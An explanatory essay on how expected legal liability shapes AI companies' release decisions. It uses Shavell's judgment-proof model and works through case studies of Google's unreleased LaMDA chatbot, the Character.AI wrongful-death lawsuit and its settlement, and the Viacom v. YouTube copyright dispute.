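# Legal liability and how large AI companies decide what to release

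## How expected liability enters a release decision

Legal liability is the obligation to answer in court for harm to someone else. A company takes on some of that obligation, along with the revenue, when it releases a product, and mostly avoids it by keeping the product in the laboratory. Managers may therefore consider the prospect of lawsuits, among other factors, when deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) system early, hold it back, or let a competitor go first.

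Economists studied decisions of this kind for nuclear plants, cars and medical devices long before chatbots existed. Their best-known result is that the same dangerous product costs a rich company more in expected court judgments than a poor one, because nobody can collect money that a company does not have. If that applies to AI, it would help explain why a large technology company sometimes holds back a product until a start-up releases something similar. It is hard to tell whether it does apply, since large companies have several other reasons to be slow.

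### What a court can order

Most of the relevant law is tort law. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, define a tort as an action that causes harm or loss and so makes the person who commits it legally liable. The purpose of tort law is to deter people from injuring others and to compensate those who are injured.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. Under a negligence rule, the maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the cyclist's lawyer must identify a test or safeguard that a reasonable maker would have used. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the injury its robot caused even if it was careful. Product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, mixes the two rules in the United States. Broadly, courts apply a rule close to strict liability when a single unit left the factory with a flaw, and one close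 to negligence when the complaint is about the design or the warnings.

A court that finds for the plaintiff can award damages, which are money, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Managers can treat damages as a business expense and ask whether the product earns enough to cover them. An injunction can take the product off the market no matter how much the company would have paid to keep it there, and it works even if the company has no money to pay damages.

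Expected liability is the chance that a product causes harm for which a court holds the company liable, multiplied by what the company would then pay. New technology makes this harder to forecast. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* lists some of the reasons: connected products are open to cyberattack, engineers struggle to predict or diagnose failures in machine-learning systems, and one product may depend on parts from many suppliers. A company therefore has to guess how often its product will hurt someone and how often a court will blame the company for it.

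### The same risk at two prices

A company's size affects its expected liability through the last part of that definition, what the company would then pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, since he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because the utility itself can lose only $100 million.

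In symbols:

expected liability = p × min(harm, assets)

Here p is the yearly chance of harm for which a court holds the company liable, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. A company that cares only about average outcomes goes ahead if its benefit exceeds the cost of its precautions plus this expected liability. Society would want it to go ahead only if the benefit exceeds the cost of precautions plus the full expected harm, p × harm.

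Suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm and would earn $50 million a year before liability. A large company that can pay in full expects to owe $100 million a year in damages, for a net loss of $50 million, so it waits. A start-up with $200 million can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $4 million a year. It expects to keep $46 million, so it releases the product. Both companies have the same opinion of the danger, and neither is reckless by its own standards. The other $96 million of expected yearly harm falls on the people the start-up injures and cannot compensate.

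The same logic applies to precautions. Suppose a safety programme costing $10 million a year cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. It saves the giant $75 million in expected liability, so the giant buys it. The product is then worth releasing, because the $50 million it earns, less $10 million for safety and $25 million in remaining expected liability, leaves $15 million. The start-up skips the programme because it would save only $3 million in expected liability, less than the programme costs.

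Those figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, which makes care more worthwhile. A third company, with $600 million in assets, would decline the $10 million programme under strict liability, because it would cut the company's expected loss from $12 million to $3 million, a saving of only $9 million. Under negligence, if courts accept the programme as reasonable care, it saves the full $12 million and the company adopts it. The giant also gains, because it can then release with the programme and expect to keep $40 million. Shavell proves more generally that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, though the poorest take too little under both.

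One technical objection is to Shavell's assumption that care requires effort rather than money, an assumption that MacMinn (2002) revisits in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. If care requires money, a poor company has a slightly perverse reason to be careful, because victims could otherwise have taken the money it spends on safety if an accident happened. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews this objection and Shavell's answer that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. In the example, the effect is worth about $50,000 on a $10 million programme.

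A more important limit is that the formula gives the two companies different expected losses only when the harm exceeds the smaller one's assets. If the worst case were $50 million, both could pay it, and both would expect to lose $1 million a year. In practice, p may also differ between them, because lawyers prefer to sue firms with enough assets to pay a large judgment.

A company can cause harm far beyond its assets more easily with software than with a nuclear plant, which takes more capital to build. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, apply Shavell's argument to start-ups that sell automated legal advice. A small company can serve thousands of users at little cost, so one systematic error may injure all of them, and the company's assets might cover very little of the damage.

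### When a rival releases first

So far each company has decided alone. Now let the start-up release its product while the giant is still waiting.

Before it had a rival, waiting cost the giant only the earnings it gave up. Now it may also lose customers for what it already sells. Suppose the start-up's product takes $60 million a year from the giant's existing business, and a competing release would prevent that loss. The giant would then lose $60 million by waiting and $50 million by releasing, so it releases, even though its legal exposure has not changed. This is the simplest reason why a company's later release is poor evidence that its earlier fear of lawsuits was fake.

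Competition can also change what companies spend on safety. Trout surveys economic work on first-mover advantages and infers that a race to be first can reduce safety spending if a dollar spent on safety gains less market share than a dollar spent on something else. He thinks companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are in such a race.

Legal uncertainty, by contrast, gives the giant a reason to wait. Suppose the 2% in the example combines a 4% chance of harm with even odds that courts will hold the maker responsible. Once someone has sued the start-up and a court has ruled, the giant will know whether makers are liable. If the ruling favours makers, the giant can enter and earn $50 million a year with little liability risk. If the ruling goes against them, the expected cost is 4% of $5 billion, or $200 million, and the giant stays out. On average,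 waiting is worth $25 million a year from the ruling onward, and the start-up has paid the legal costs. The giant could seek a ruling itself by releasing now, but it would expect to lose $50 million a year until the ruling came.

This second-mover advantage depends on somebody suing the company that releases first. A start-up without money is a poor target, so the law it is testing may stay unclear. A case that ends in a private settlement also leaves no ruling. Lawsuits often take years, and if customers choose a supplier within months, the large company will have to release its product before the courts have clarified much.

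Finally, a rival's release affects what counts as reasonable care. Courts use industry custom as a benchmark for liability, and Amir and colleagues argue that this makes companies more timid about new technology. The first company to release a product has no established practice to point to. Once several competitors sell similar products with similar warnings and filters, a newcomer can defend itself by showing that it did the same. But custom can also become stricter, so a company without an age check looks careless if all its competitors have added one. Custom also gives little protection under strict liability, where reasonable care is no defence.

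### Liability and the date of launch

Shavell's model covers whether a company acts, but not when. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) study timing in *Smart Products*, using self-driving cars as their case. In their model, one company can develop a self-driving car to sell alongside ordinary ones. It starts with no safety knowledge, spends money over time to build it up, and chooses when to start selling and at what price. The accident rate falls as this knowledge grows. A liability rule assigns the company a share of the damage from each accident, from zero to 100%, and leaves the rest with the buyer. At zero, the company faces no more liability than makers of ordinary cars do.

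The economists used figures from the US car market where they could, such as 7.4 insurance claims a year per 100 cars and about $39,000 of damage per accident, to calculate the company's best plan. A larger share of liability delays the launch. At 29%, the car reaches the market after a little over seven years. Above 29%, the company never invests or launches.

More liability eventually makes the car safer, but for roughly the first eight years the company with no extra liability has the most safety knowledge. The strictest workable rule takes about 20 years to produce the safest car. Safety spending pays off through sales, so a company that expects to start late and sell few cars has little reason to spend early.

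The split of liability between buyer and maker matters because Dawid and Muehlheusser assume that buyers are partly judgment-proof: they discount large losses because they are underinsured or could never pay them. Shifting liability to a company that can pay makes the company account for the costs that buyers neglect. If buyers took full account of the accident costs left to them, moving a dollar of liability to the maker would simply raise the price by a dollar.

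The paper also models a negligence rule, under which the company owes full damages if its cars fall below a safety standard and nothing if they meet it. The company then invests faster to reach the standard sooner. A demanding standard still delays the launch, and unless it is extremely demanding, long-run safety is the same as it would be without extra liability. Even without extra liability, the company spends on safety because buyers pay less for a dangerous car.

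The direction of the effect looks sound, but the 29% is not a measurement, because no data existed on the cost of building safety knowledge and Dawid and Muehlheusser picked values for which a threshold would exist. The company would launch at any liability share if safety research were cheap enough, and would never launch if it were expensive enough. The model also has only one innovator, which can delay without a rival launching first and can always pay its share. Their paper cites a survey of firms that McGuire published in 1988. About a third of respondents said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products. The measured effects in other industries are also mixed.

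### What the formula leaves out

Liability makes a large company fully account for a possible harm only if the company could pay for it. Shavell notes that drugs with bad side effects, explosions or toxic releases could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises. Suppose a product has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion a year. A company with $400 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $400 million a year. If the product earns $1 billion a year, the company releases it, just as a start-up with few assets would release a product that risks a smaller accident.

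Whether an AI company could pay for an accident depends on the size of the liability. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one firm. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it and that the start-ups probably could not, though he is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic because investors might rescue them. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies' finances have changed a great deal since. The $20 billion is also a limit on insurance and doesn't estimate how much damage an accident could cause.

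The start-up may also be less willing to release than the formula implies. Bankruptcy costs its owners their future profits as well as their present assets, a point that Trout takes from the economists Evans and Gilpatric. Suppose the start-up has $200 million in the bank and its owners expect future profits worth $3 billion today. A disaster would now cost them $3.2 billion, and 2% of that is $64 million, more than the $50 million they would earn by releasing, so they wait. But if the start-up will run out of cash next year unless it releases, waiting would not protect those future profits. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies that mainly fear ruin by lawsuit may take more care than is efficient, while companies that mainly fear ruin by poor sales take even less than Shavell's argument predicts.

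A large company can also try to limit its liability by putting a risky product in a separate company with few assets. Courts sometimes hold the parent liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, and the parent has to guess whether they would. Shavell lists veil piercing among the possible remedies for defendants who can't pay the full damages they owe.

Companies may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. A famous company has more reputation to lose from an embarrassing product. Dawid and Muehlheusser quote Dieter Zetsche, then head of the carmaker Daimler, as arguing that the public would not tolerate self-driving cars even if they killed a tenth as many people as ordinary ones. A company that believes him has reason to wait even if it expects to win every lawsuit. An established company may also make a lot of money from an older product that the new one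 would replace, while a start-up has no older product to protect. The new product may also not work well enough, or may cost too much to run for hundreds of millions of users.

Shavell's argument predicts that a large company will hold back a product that a start-up would release. Concerns about reputation, lost revenue and running costs predict the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that liability decided anything. Trout judges that other forces outweigh judgment-proofness among frontier AI companies, including the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and founders' overconfidence.

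### What companies can do about it

A company has more options than releasing or waiting. The table lists eight ways it can respond to expected liability, each with a reason unrelated to liability why it might do the same thing.

| Response | Effect on expected liability | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Avoids new exposure while rivals' cases clarify the law | The product is poor, or would eat into existing sales |
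| Buy or license | Buying a company usually brings its liabilities along; a licence may leave some with the seller | Quicker than building the product |
| Shift the risk | Users, suppliers or partners bear the loss by contract | Clear terms help to close sales |
| Copy | Brings the company within industry custom | The rival has shown that customers want it |
| Alter the product | Lowers the chance of harm and helps to prove reasonable care | Customers pay more for a better product |
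| Pause | Stops new harm but not claims over past harm | Bad press, or a fault that engineers need time to fix |
| Insure | Swaps a rare large payment for a regular premium | Business customers demand proof of cover |
| Seek a legal limit | Reduces what a court can award, or who can sue | One national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty |

Companies often shift risk through contract terms. Amir and colleagues found that many providers of automated legal help put broad liability waivers in their terms of service and call their product "legal information" or "self-help", even though it works as advice. A company can also shift risk through an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages. A supplier that indemnifies its customers takes on their risk. A large company that gets an indemnity from a small one should check whether the small one could pay.

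Making a product safer can pay for itself, but how well depends partly on the law. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives the example of a CT scanner that displays the radiation dose and warns the operator when it is too high. The profit from this feature depends on whether regulators require it and on how much courts award in damages when a patient gets too much radiation. The maker saves less by adding the feature if those awards are small.

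Insurance is least attractive to companies that couldn't afford to compensate their victims. At a fair price, full cover for the example's $5 billion disaster costs $100 million a year. The start-up would spend $96 million of that insuring losses it would never bear. In Shavell's model, a company in that position buys no cover if it cares only about average outcomes, which is why he considers making insurance compulsory.

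The law can limit a company's liability in several ways. A liability cap limits the total a company can be made to pay. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. A safe harbor shields a company that meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbor that would protect developers who earn a private safety certificate from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

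Distinguishing a legal motive from other motives requires evidence about the order of events and who bears the risk. If a company releases an unchanged product soon after a favourable ruling, or soon after a partner agrees to cover its legal bills, improved quality cannot be the explanation. If it holds the product back despite such a promise, fear of damages was probably not the main obstacle. Internal documents also help, but American law generally lets a company keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of evidence. The documents that become public may therefore show much concern about quality and reputation and very little about lawsuits, even when lawsuits were the main concern.

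## Google's unreleased chatbot and the start-up its makers founded

Google had a working chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI, then a much smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google did not release its chatbot, and two of the engineers who built it left to found Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. In 2024 Google made a deal, reported at $2.7 billion, to license the start-up's technology and rehire the two engineers. By then a 14-year-old user of the start-up's app had killed himself, and his mother, Megan Garcia, soon sued Google and Character.AI.

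The story fits Shavell's prediction that a rich company will hold back a product that a poor one would release, but it also fits several explanations that don't involve lawsuits.

### From Meena to Bard

The fullest account of the early years is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Google first described it, under the name Meena, in a January 2020 research paper. The team asked to release Meena, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

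De Freitas and Shazeer persisted, asking Google to give outside researchers access, open a public demonstration, and build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not approve the demonstration. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, asked the two men to stay without promising them a release. They left, and in November 2021 they incorporated Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI.

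Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it dismissed that year after he claimed the chatbot was sentient. He said the controversy over his claim put executives off. In August, Google let people try LaMDA in an app that offered a few structured scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* recounts. Character.AI opened to the public a month later. Shazeer told the Washington Post that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". Garcia (2024) later quoted this remark against him in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*.

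About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at an all-hands meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity (CNBC report, reposted by Newsio, 2022). Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively". He and Pichai argued that a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users.

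ChatGPT's success reportedly set off a "code red" inside Google. On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Bard would go first to "trusted testers" and then to the public within weeks. Google released it to the public in March, to tepid reviews. In a New York Times interview, preserved in News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, Pichai said Google had put a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. In April he told CBS that Google was holding back more advanced versions for testing (transcribed in AIwire, 2023).

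### The reasons for waiting

Three people who worked on or near the chatbot have since discussed the delay. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz interviewed Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* covers the recollections of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind laboratory who by then headed Microsoft's AI business. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) covers the account Pichai gave on a podcast.

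The table shows their reasons beside the ones people gave at the time. The last column lists the legal claims each problem might also have led to.

| Date of statement | Speaker | Reason for waiting | Possible legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Dean, in Newsio | Reputation; false, biased or toxic answers | Defamation, discrimination |
| March 2023 | Nemade, in Fox Business | Meena fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness | Injury, discrimination |
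| March 2023 | Current and former employees, in Fox Business | Danger to reputation and to search advertising | None |
| April 2023 | Pichai, in AIwire | Time for society to adjust; user feedback; stronger safety layers | Injury |
| October 2023 | Nemade, in Kantrowitz | Public relations, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay | None |
| 2024 or later | Suleyman, in ITPro | Colleagues feared invented answers, safety problems and harm to search | Defamation, injury |
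| April 2026 | Pichai, in Free Press Journal | Dangerous or inconsistent answers; too little training on human feedback | Injury |

Nobody in the table gives a lawsuit as the reason. Tay, for instance, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, was a public-relations disaster rather than a legal one. The advertising problem was purely commercial. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* points out that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation.

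Safety and accuracy are harder to classify, because a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person embarrasses its maker and may also defame that person. Google's search engine had better protection, because a federal law known as Section 230 broadly shields online services from liability for what other people publish, whereas a chatbot composes its own text. Garcia's lawyers later argued on this basis that Character.AI was responsible for its own content. Google's lawyers may well have raised the point privately, and privilege would keep their advice confidential, but nothing in the public accounts shows that it determined Google's decision.

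Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, so his account is more reliable on Google's refusal to release Meena than on the debates of 2022. He attributed the refusal to Google's principles in one interview and to public relations in the other. The first may be the official reason and the second his view of the actual one. Suleyman's account also calls for caution, because he was speaking as a competitor and the article about him gives inconsistent dates. It places him at Google when ChatGPT launched, but also says he had started another company months earlier.

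Pichai knows more than either of them about why Google waited, but he was answering the charge that he had missed the chatbot boom, so one would expect him to say that Google had higher standards. Dean's remarks at the December 2022 meeting support part of this explanation. He told staff that the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout and that such models "can make stuff up".

### What changed in two months

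Concerns about quality may explain Google's delay, but not its decision to stop waiting in February 2023, only two months after the all-hands meeting. Bard ran on LaMDA, and Google told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted testers to have the chatbot even if it wasn't perfect. Mollman (2023) reported that employees were soon questioning Pichai about a "demoralizing" first demonstration.

The courts had not made a release legally safer either. Garcia's suit, which she describes as the first in the United States to blame an AI company for a wrongful death, was still 20 months away. If Google had been waiting for a smaller company to test the law, it stopped waiting long before there was any result.

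The competition had changed, though. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI in January and was about to build OpenAI's technology into Bing, a direct rival to Google Search. Waiting had protected Google's search business but now threatened it. As with the giant in the earlier numerical example, the reversal shows that competition could outweigh any worries Google had about lawsuits, not that it never had any.

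Lemoine predicted this reversal shortly after ChatGPT appeared, telling TheWrap that Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if a rival product became a real threat. His prediction is better evidence than a memory would be, because he made it before he knew the outcome. The same article suggested that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have received, and that people would learn from it to be sceptical of chatbots. Google could gain that kind of second-mover advantage within weeks, without waiting for a court ruling.

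Google may instead have misjudged demand, and some evidence supports this. Dean told staff that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", which sounds as if he had only just learned of that need. Google also told the Journal that the excitement around chatbots was a reason to give Bard to testers. Nemade believes that Google would have kept the technology unreleased if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act.

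But De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues years earlier that chatbots would transform search. According to Suleyman, about half the people at Google agreed, and one of the sceptics' objections was that a chatbot would undermine the search business. Sceptics who raised that objection must have expected people to want the product. Google probably made a narrower misjudgement, underestimating how readily people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes and how soon a rival would find that out.

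### Whether Character.AI carried the risk for Google

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out the history between Character.AI and Google as Garcia alleged it. In May 2023 the start-up began using Google's cloud computing and gave Google a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 it announced that Google would take a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google withdrew the note and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and several other key employees. Fortune (2025) reports a price of $2.7 billion for the deal, and says that Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's flagship model.

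Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, after using the app for ten months. In October she sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and that the company had released them without adequate safeguards.

She also alleged that Google considered a public chatbot too dangerous to its brand to release under its own name, that everyone involved understood the founders would have to leave to get round Google's policies, and that Character.AI became the "vehicle" for technology that Google would eventually control. She made these claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff suspects but does not know at first hand.

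The claim that Google planned for a start-up to take its risks is weak. Pichai tried to keep both men. If Google had wanted a start-up to take its risks, it would have let them go or invested in them from the beginning. Google also couldn't count on getting them back. One of Garcia's own footnotes cites a Financial Times report from May 2024 that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were competing for a partnership with Character.AI. And $2.7 billion is a high price for two engineers and a model that Google could have kept by allowing a public demonstration.

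Shazeer denied the theory under oath. His motion to dismiss the case against him, attached to Garcia (2025), *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, cites his declaration that Google's policies "had nothing to do with" his leaving and that he did not consider returning for nearly two years. But before anyone sued him, he told a conference that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", as Futurism reports. Garcia was probably right that the founders left to escape Google's caution, but that doesn't mean Google sent them.

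A weaker version of the theory doesn't require Google to have planned anything. Google declined to run an experiment, rented computers to the people who did, and paid for the results once they looked valuable. Whether that arrangement put less money at risk depends on the number of claims. According to Shazeer's motion, Character.AI raised nearly $50 million around the time it was formed and $150 million more in March 2023. A company with $50 million could probably pay one bereaved family, so for a single claim it may have had as much to lose as Google. But Insurance Journal (2025) put the app's active users at more than 20 million, and if it had injured even a small fraction of them, the victims could have collected far more from Google than from the start-up.

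The law mostly allows founders to benefit from that difference. Garcia asked the court to pierce the corporate veil so that she could sue the two founders, both Californians, in Florida. She had to show that they controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Shazeer's lawyers replied that even a company formed to avoid Google's safety rules would not meet the test. They quoted an earlier federal decision in Florida that creating a company to limit liability is not improper conduct. The judge gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence.

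### The claims against Google

Google asked the court to dismiss the case against it, calling its roles as investor, cloud supplier and former employer "far too tenuously connected" to the harm. In May 2025 the judge refused. At that stage of a lawsuit, the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the rest proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in its conversations. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects.

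Two theories kept Google in the case, and neither depended on its owning any part of Character.AI.

The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Such a company can be liable if its part is defective, or if it plays a substantial role in building the part into a product and this makes the product defective. The judge held that Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, as well as specialised chips without which the app could not have existed, and the judge found these allegations sufficient.

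The second theory was aiding and abetting, which required Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing and to have given substantial help. The judge distinguished Google's alleged help from a Supreme Court case in which the terrorist group ISIS had used Twitter like any other member of the public, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud service to one customer. For the knowledge requirement, she relied on Garcia's allegation that Google's own researchers had reported the dangers of LaMDA.

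That last step gives companies a reason to do less research into risks. Google's research may have been one reason it did not release LaMDA, and the same research then became evidence that Google knew what it was helping Character.AI to sell. A manager who reads the ruling might refuse to supply a reckless customer, which would be a good result, but might also commission less research or ask for fewer written reports.

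The inference might not have held up until a verdict. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence that Google or Character.AI had fixed the early problems. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Matt Bergman, a lawyer for Garcia, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker, but the judge had decided only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue.

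### What the licence protected

Google stressed that it had only a licensing agreement with Character.AI and no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. The distinction mattered somewhat, because Google would probably have taken on the claims against Character Technologies if it had bought the company.

Garcia also claimed that Google had unjustly enriched itself by obtaining models trained on users' conversations. The judge held that this benefit was too indirect to support the claim, which survived against Google only because Garcia alleged that Google had received her son's data as well.

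But Sewell died five months before the licensing deal, and the two main theories against Google rested on the technology and computing power it had allegedly supplied before his death. To avoid those claims, Google would have had to turn Character.AI away as a customer in 2023, whatever form the later deal took.

It is also doubtful that Google chose a licence to avoid lawsuits like Garcia's. Garcia herself alleged in her complaint that AI companies were using such deals to escape antitrust scrutiny. Regulators were already examining Microsoft's similar deal with the start-up Inflection and Amazon's with another start-up, Adept.

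Garcia had also alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If so, the deal would have made Character.AI less able to compensate anyone, the outcome Shavell warns about. Shazeer's lawyers answered that the licence had brought the start-up more funding, and that the company still had enough capital to operate under a new chief executive.

Character.AI, both founders and Google agreed to settle before any jury reached a verdict. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the agreement, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's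 case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

Google spent about 15 months defending itself over an app that it said it "did not create, design, or manage", and then joined the settlement. Settling is not an admission of fault, since a company may do so to save legal costs or to keep its internal documents out of a trial. Google's share of the payment would be the best measure of what the separation was worth. If Character.AI paid nearly all of it, keeping the start-up separate saved Google money even though it did not keep Google out of court.

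## Google Video, YouTube and copyright claims

In 2006, eighteen years before its deal with Character.AI, Google was losing to the start-up YouTube in online video. Google's own service, Google Video, was cautious, while YouTube was looser and grew much faster. That October, Google agreed to buy YouTube for $1.65 billion in stock. The media company Viacom then sued both companies for copyright infringement, and its lawyers obtained a large collection of internal emails. Nothing comparable about Google's chatbot has become public.

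Viacom (2010) chose the most damaging emails for its statement of facts, hoping to win the case. In a companion filing, Viacom printed Google's answers beside its own allegations, which helps correct for this selection.

### How the two services handled copyright

Until September 2006, Google employees checked every video that users uploaded to Google Video before anyone else could watch it. They looked for copyright violations, pornography and violence. In June 2006, the manager of the review team reported that her staff caught about 10% of uploads, roughly nine in ten of them for copyright. Google also searched its site for terms such as "Daily Show" to find clips of Viacom's programmes.

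YouTube opened in April 2005 and had no such check. Its founders, Chad Hurley, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim, argued by email about what to remove. In September 2005 they decided to remove whole films and television episodes but keep shorter material such as news, sport and commercials. Chen estimated that removing everything that infringed copyright would cut the site's daily views from 100,000 to about 20,000. He also thought the law protected YouTube as long as it took a video down when the copyright owner complained.

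That belief influenced a product decision in which fear of liability made YouTube less careful. In the same month YouTube added a button that let users report a video as copyrighted, then removed it about two weeks later. Hurley's email explained that if YouTube received such reports and did not act on them, it "could be held liable for being served a notice". Without the button, copyright owners would have to find the videos themselves. YouTube's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Partial Summary Judgment* later called the flagging process ineffective, which may also be true, but Hurley didn't give that reason at the time.

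YouTube's owners stood to gain far more than they could lose. Sequoia Capital, the largest venture investor, put in about $9 million and received Google shares worth $516 million. Shavell's argument implies that people in that position will take legal risks. But the owners also had a reason to be cautious, much as in Evans and Gilpatric's model, because they might sell the company. In August 2005 Hurley wanted to remove more copyrighted clips because television executives might one day buy YouTube "for big money". Chen answered that the worst likely outcome was a letter from a network's lawyers, after which YouTube would take the clip down.

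### The safe harbor and what counts as knowledge

Chen was relying on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added section 512(c) to the US copyright statute. This section is a safe harbor for companies that host other people's material. Cabranes (2012) explained for the federal appeals court in New York, in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, that it limits a host's liability for infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction.

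The protection depends partly on what the host knows, as JD Supra's *Viacom Lives to Fight Another Day* explains. A host must not actually know that material on its system infringes copyright, or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. If it gains either kind of knowledge, it can keep its protection by removing the material promptly. A host also gets no protection if it can control the infringing activity and profits directly from it.

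YouTube knew that its users were infringing copyright on a large scale, so the case depended on whether such general knowledge was enough, and the appeals court held that it was not. According to Fordham IPLJ's *With YouTube in Its Cites* (2012), the judges reasoned that a host can remove only material it can identify, so only knowledge of specific instances counts. Viacom objected that this left no difference between actual and red-flag knowledge. The court replied that actual knowledge depends on what the host believed, while red-flag knowledge depends on what would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the same facts.

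If a manager reads a survey showing that half the videos on her site are pirated, the site keeps its protection even if she does nothing. But if a colleague sends her a link to an obviously pirated episode, the site has to remove it promptly or risk losing protection for that episode. The rule spares hosts the impossible task of checking every upload, but it also gives them a reason not to look closely.

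If the safe harbor brings p in the earlier formula close to zero, a rich host expects to pay little more than a poor one. The safe harbor should then shrink the gap between Google and a start-up, as long as Google trusts that it will be protected.

### What Google's staff wrote about YouTube

In January 2006 Peter Chane, a senior product manager at Google Video, told a colleague that the service lacked a video available on YouTube because Google had a "zero tolerance policy" for copyrighted content. He wrote that YouTube had an advantage because "they aren't the target that we are", and that YouTube's managers knew this and planned to exploit it.

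This is unusually direct evidence that someone inside a large company thought its size made it more exposed than a small rival. Google disputed the last part, citing Chane's testimony that YouTube's managers had not told him of such a plan. It also said the exchange concerned videos whose owners did not seem to mind that they were online. Neither answer contradicts his remark that Google was a bigger target, though he may have been thinking of hostile media companies and bad press as well as damages.

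By May 2006 YouTube had far more users, videos and views than Google Video, as both sides agreed in court. A Google presentation that month attributed YouTube's growth partly to its "liberal copyright policy", under which YouTube did not screen videos in advance and waited for owners to complain. Google's managers debated whether to do the same. David Eun, the vice president who negotiated with content owners, told chief executive Eric Schmidt that relaxing enforcement would inevitably damage Google's relationships with them. According to Eun's messages, he and co-founder Sergey Brin opposed the change and Schmidt supported it.

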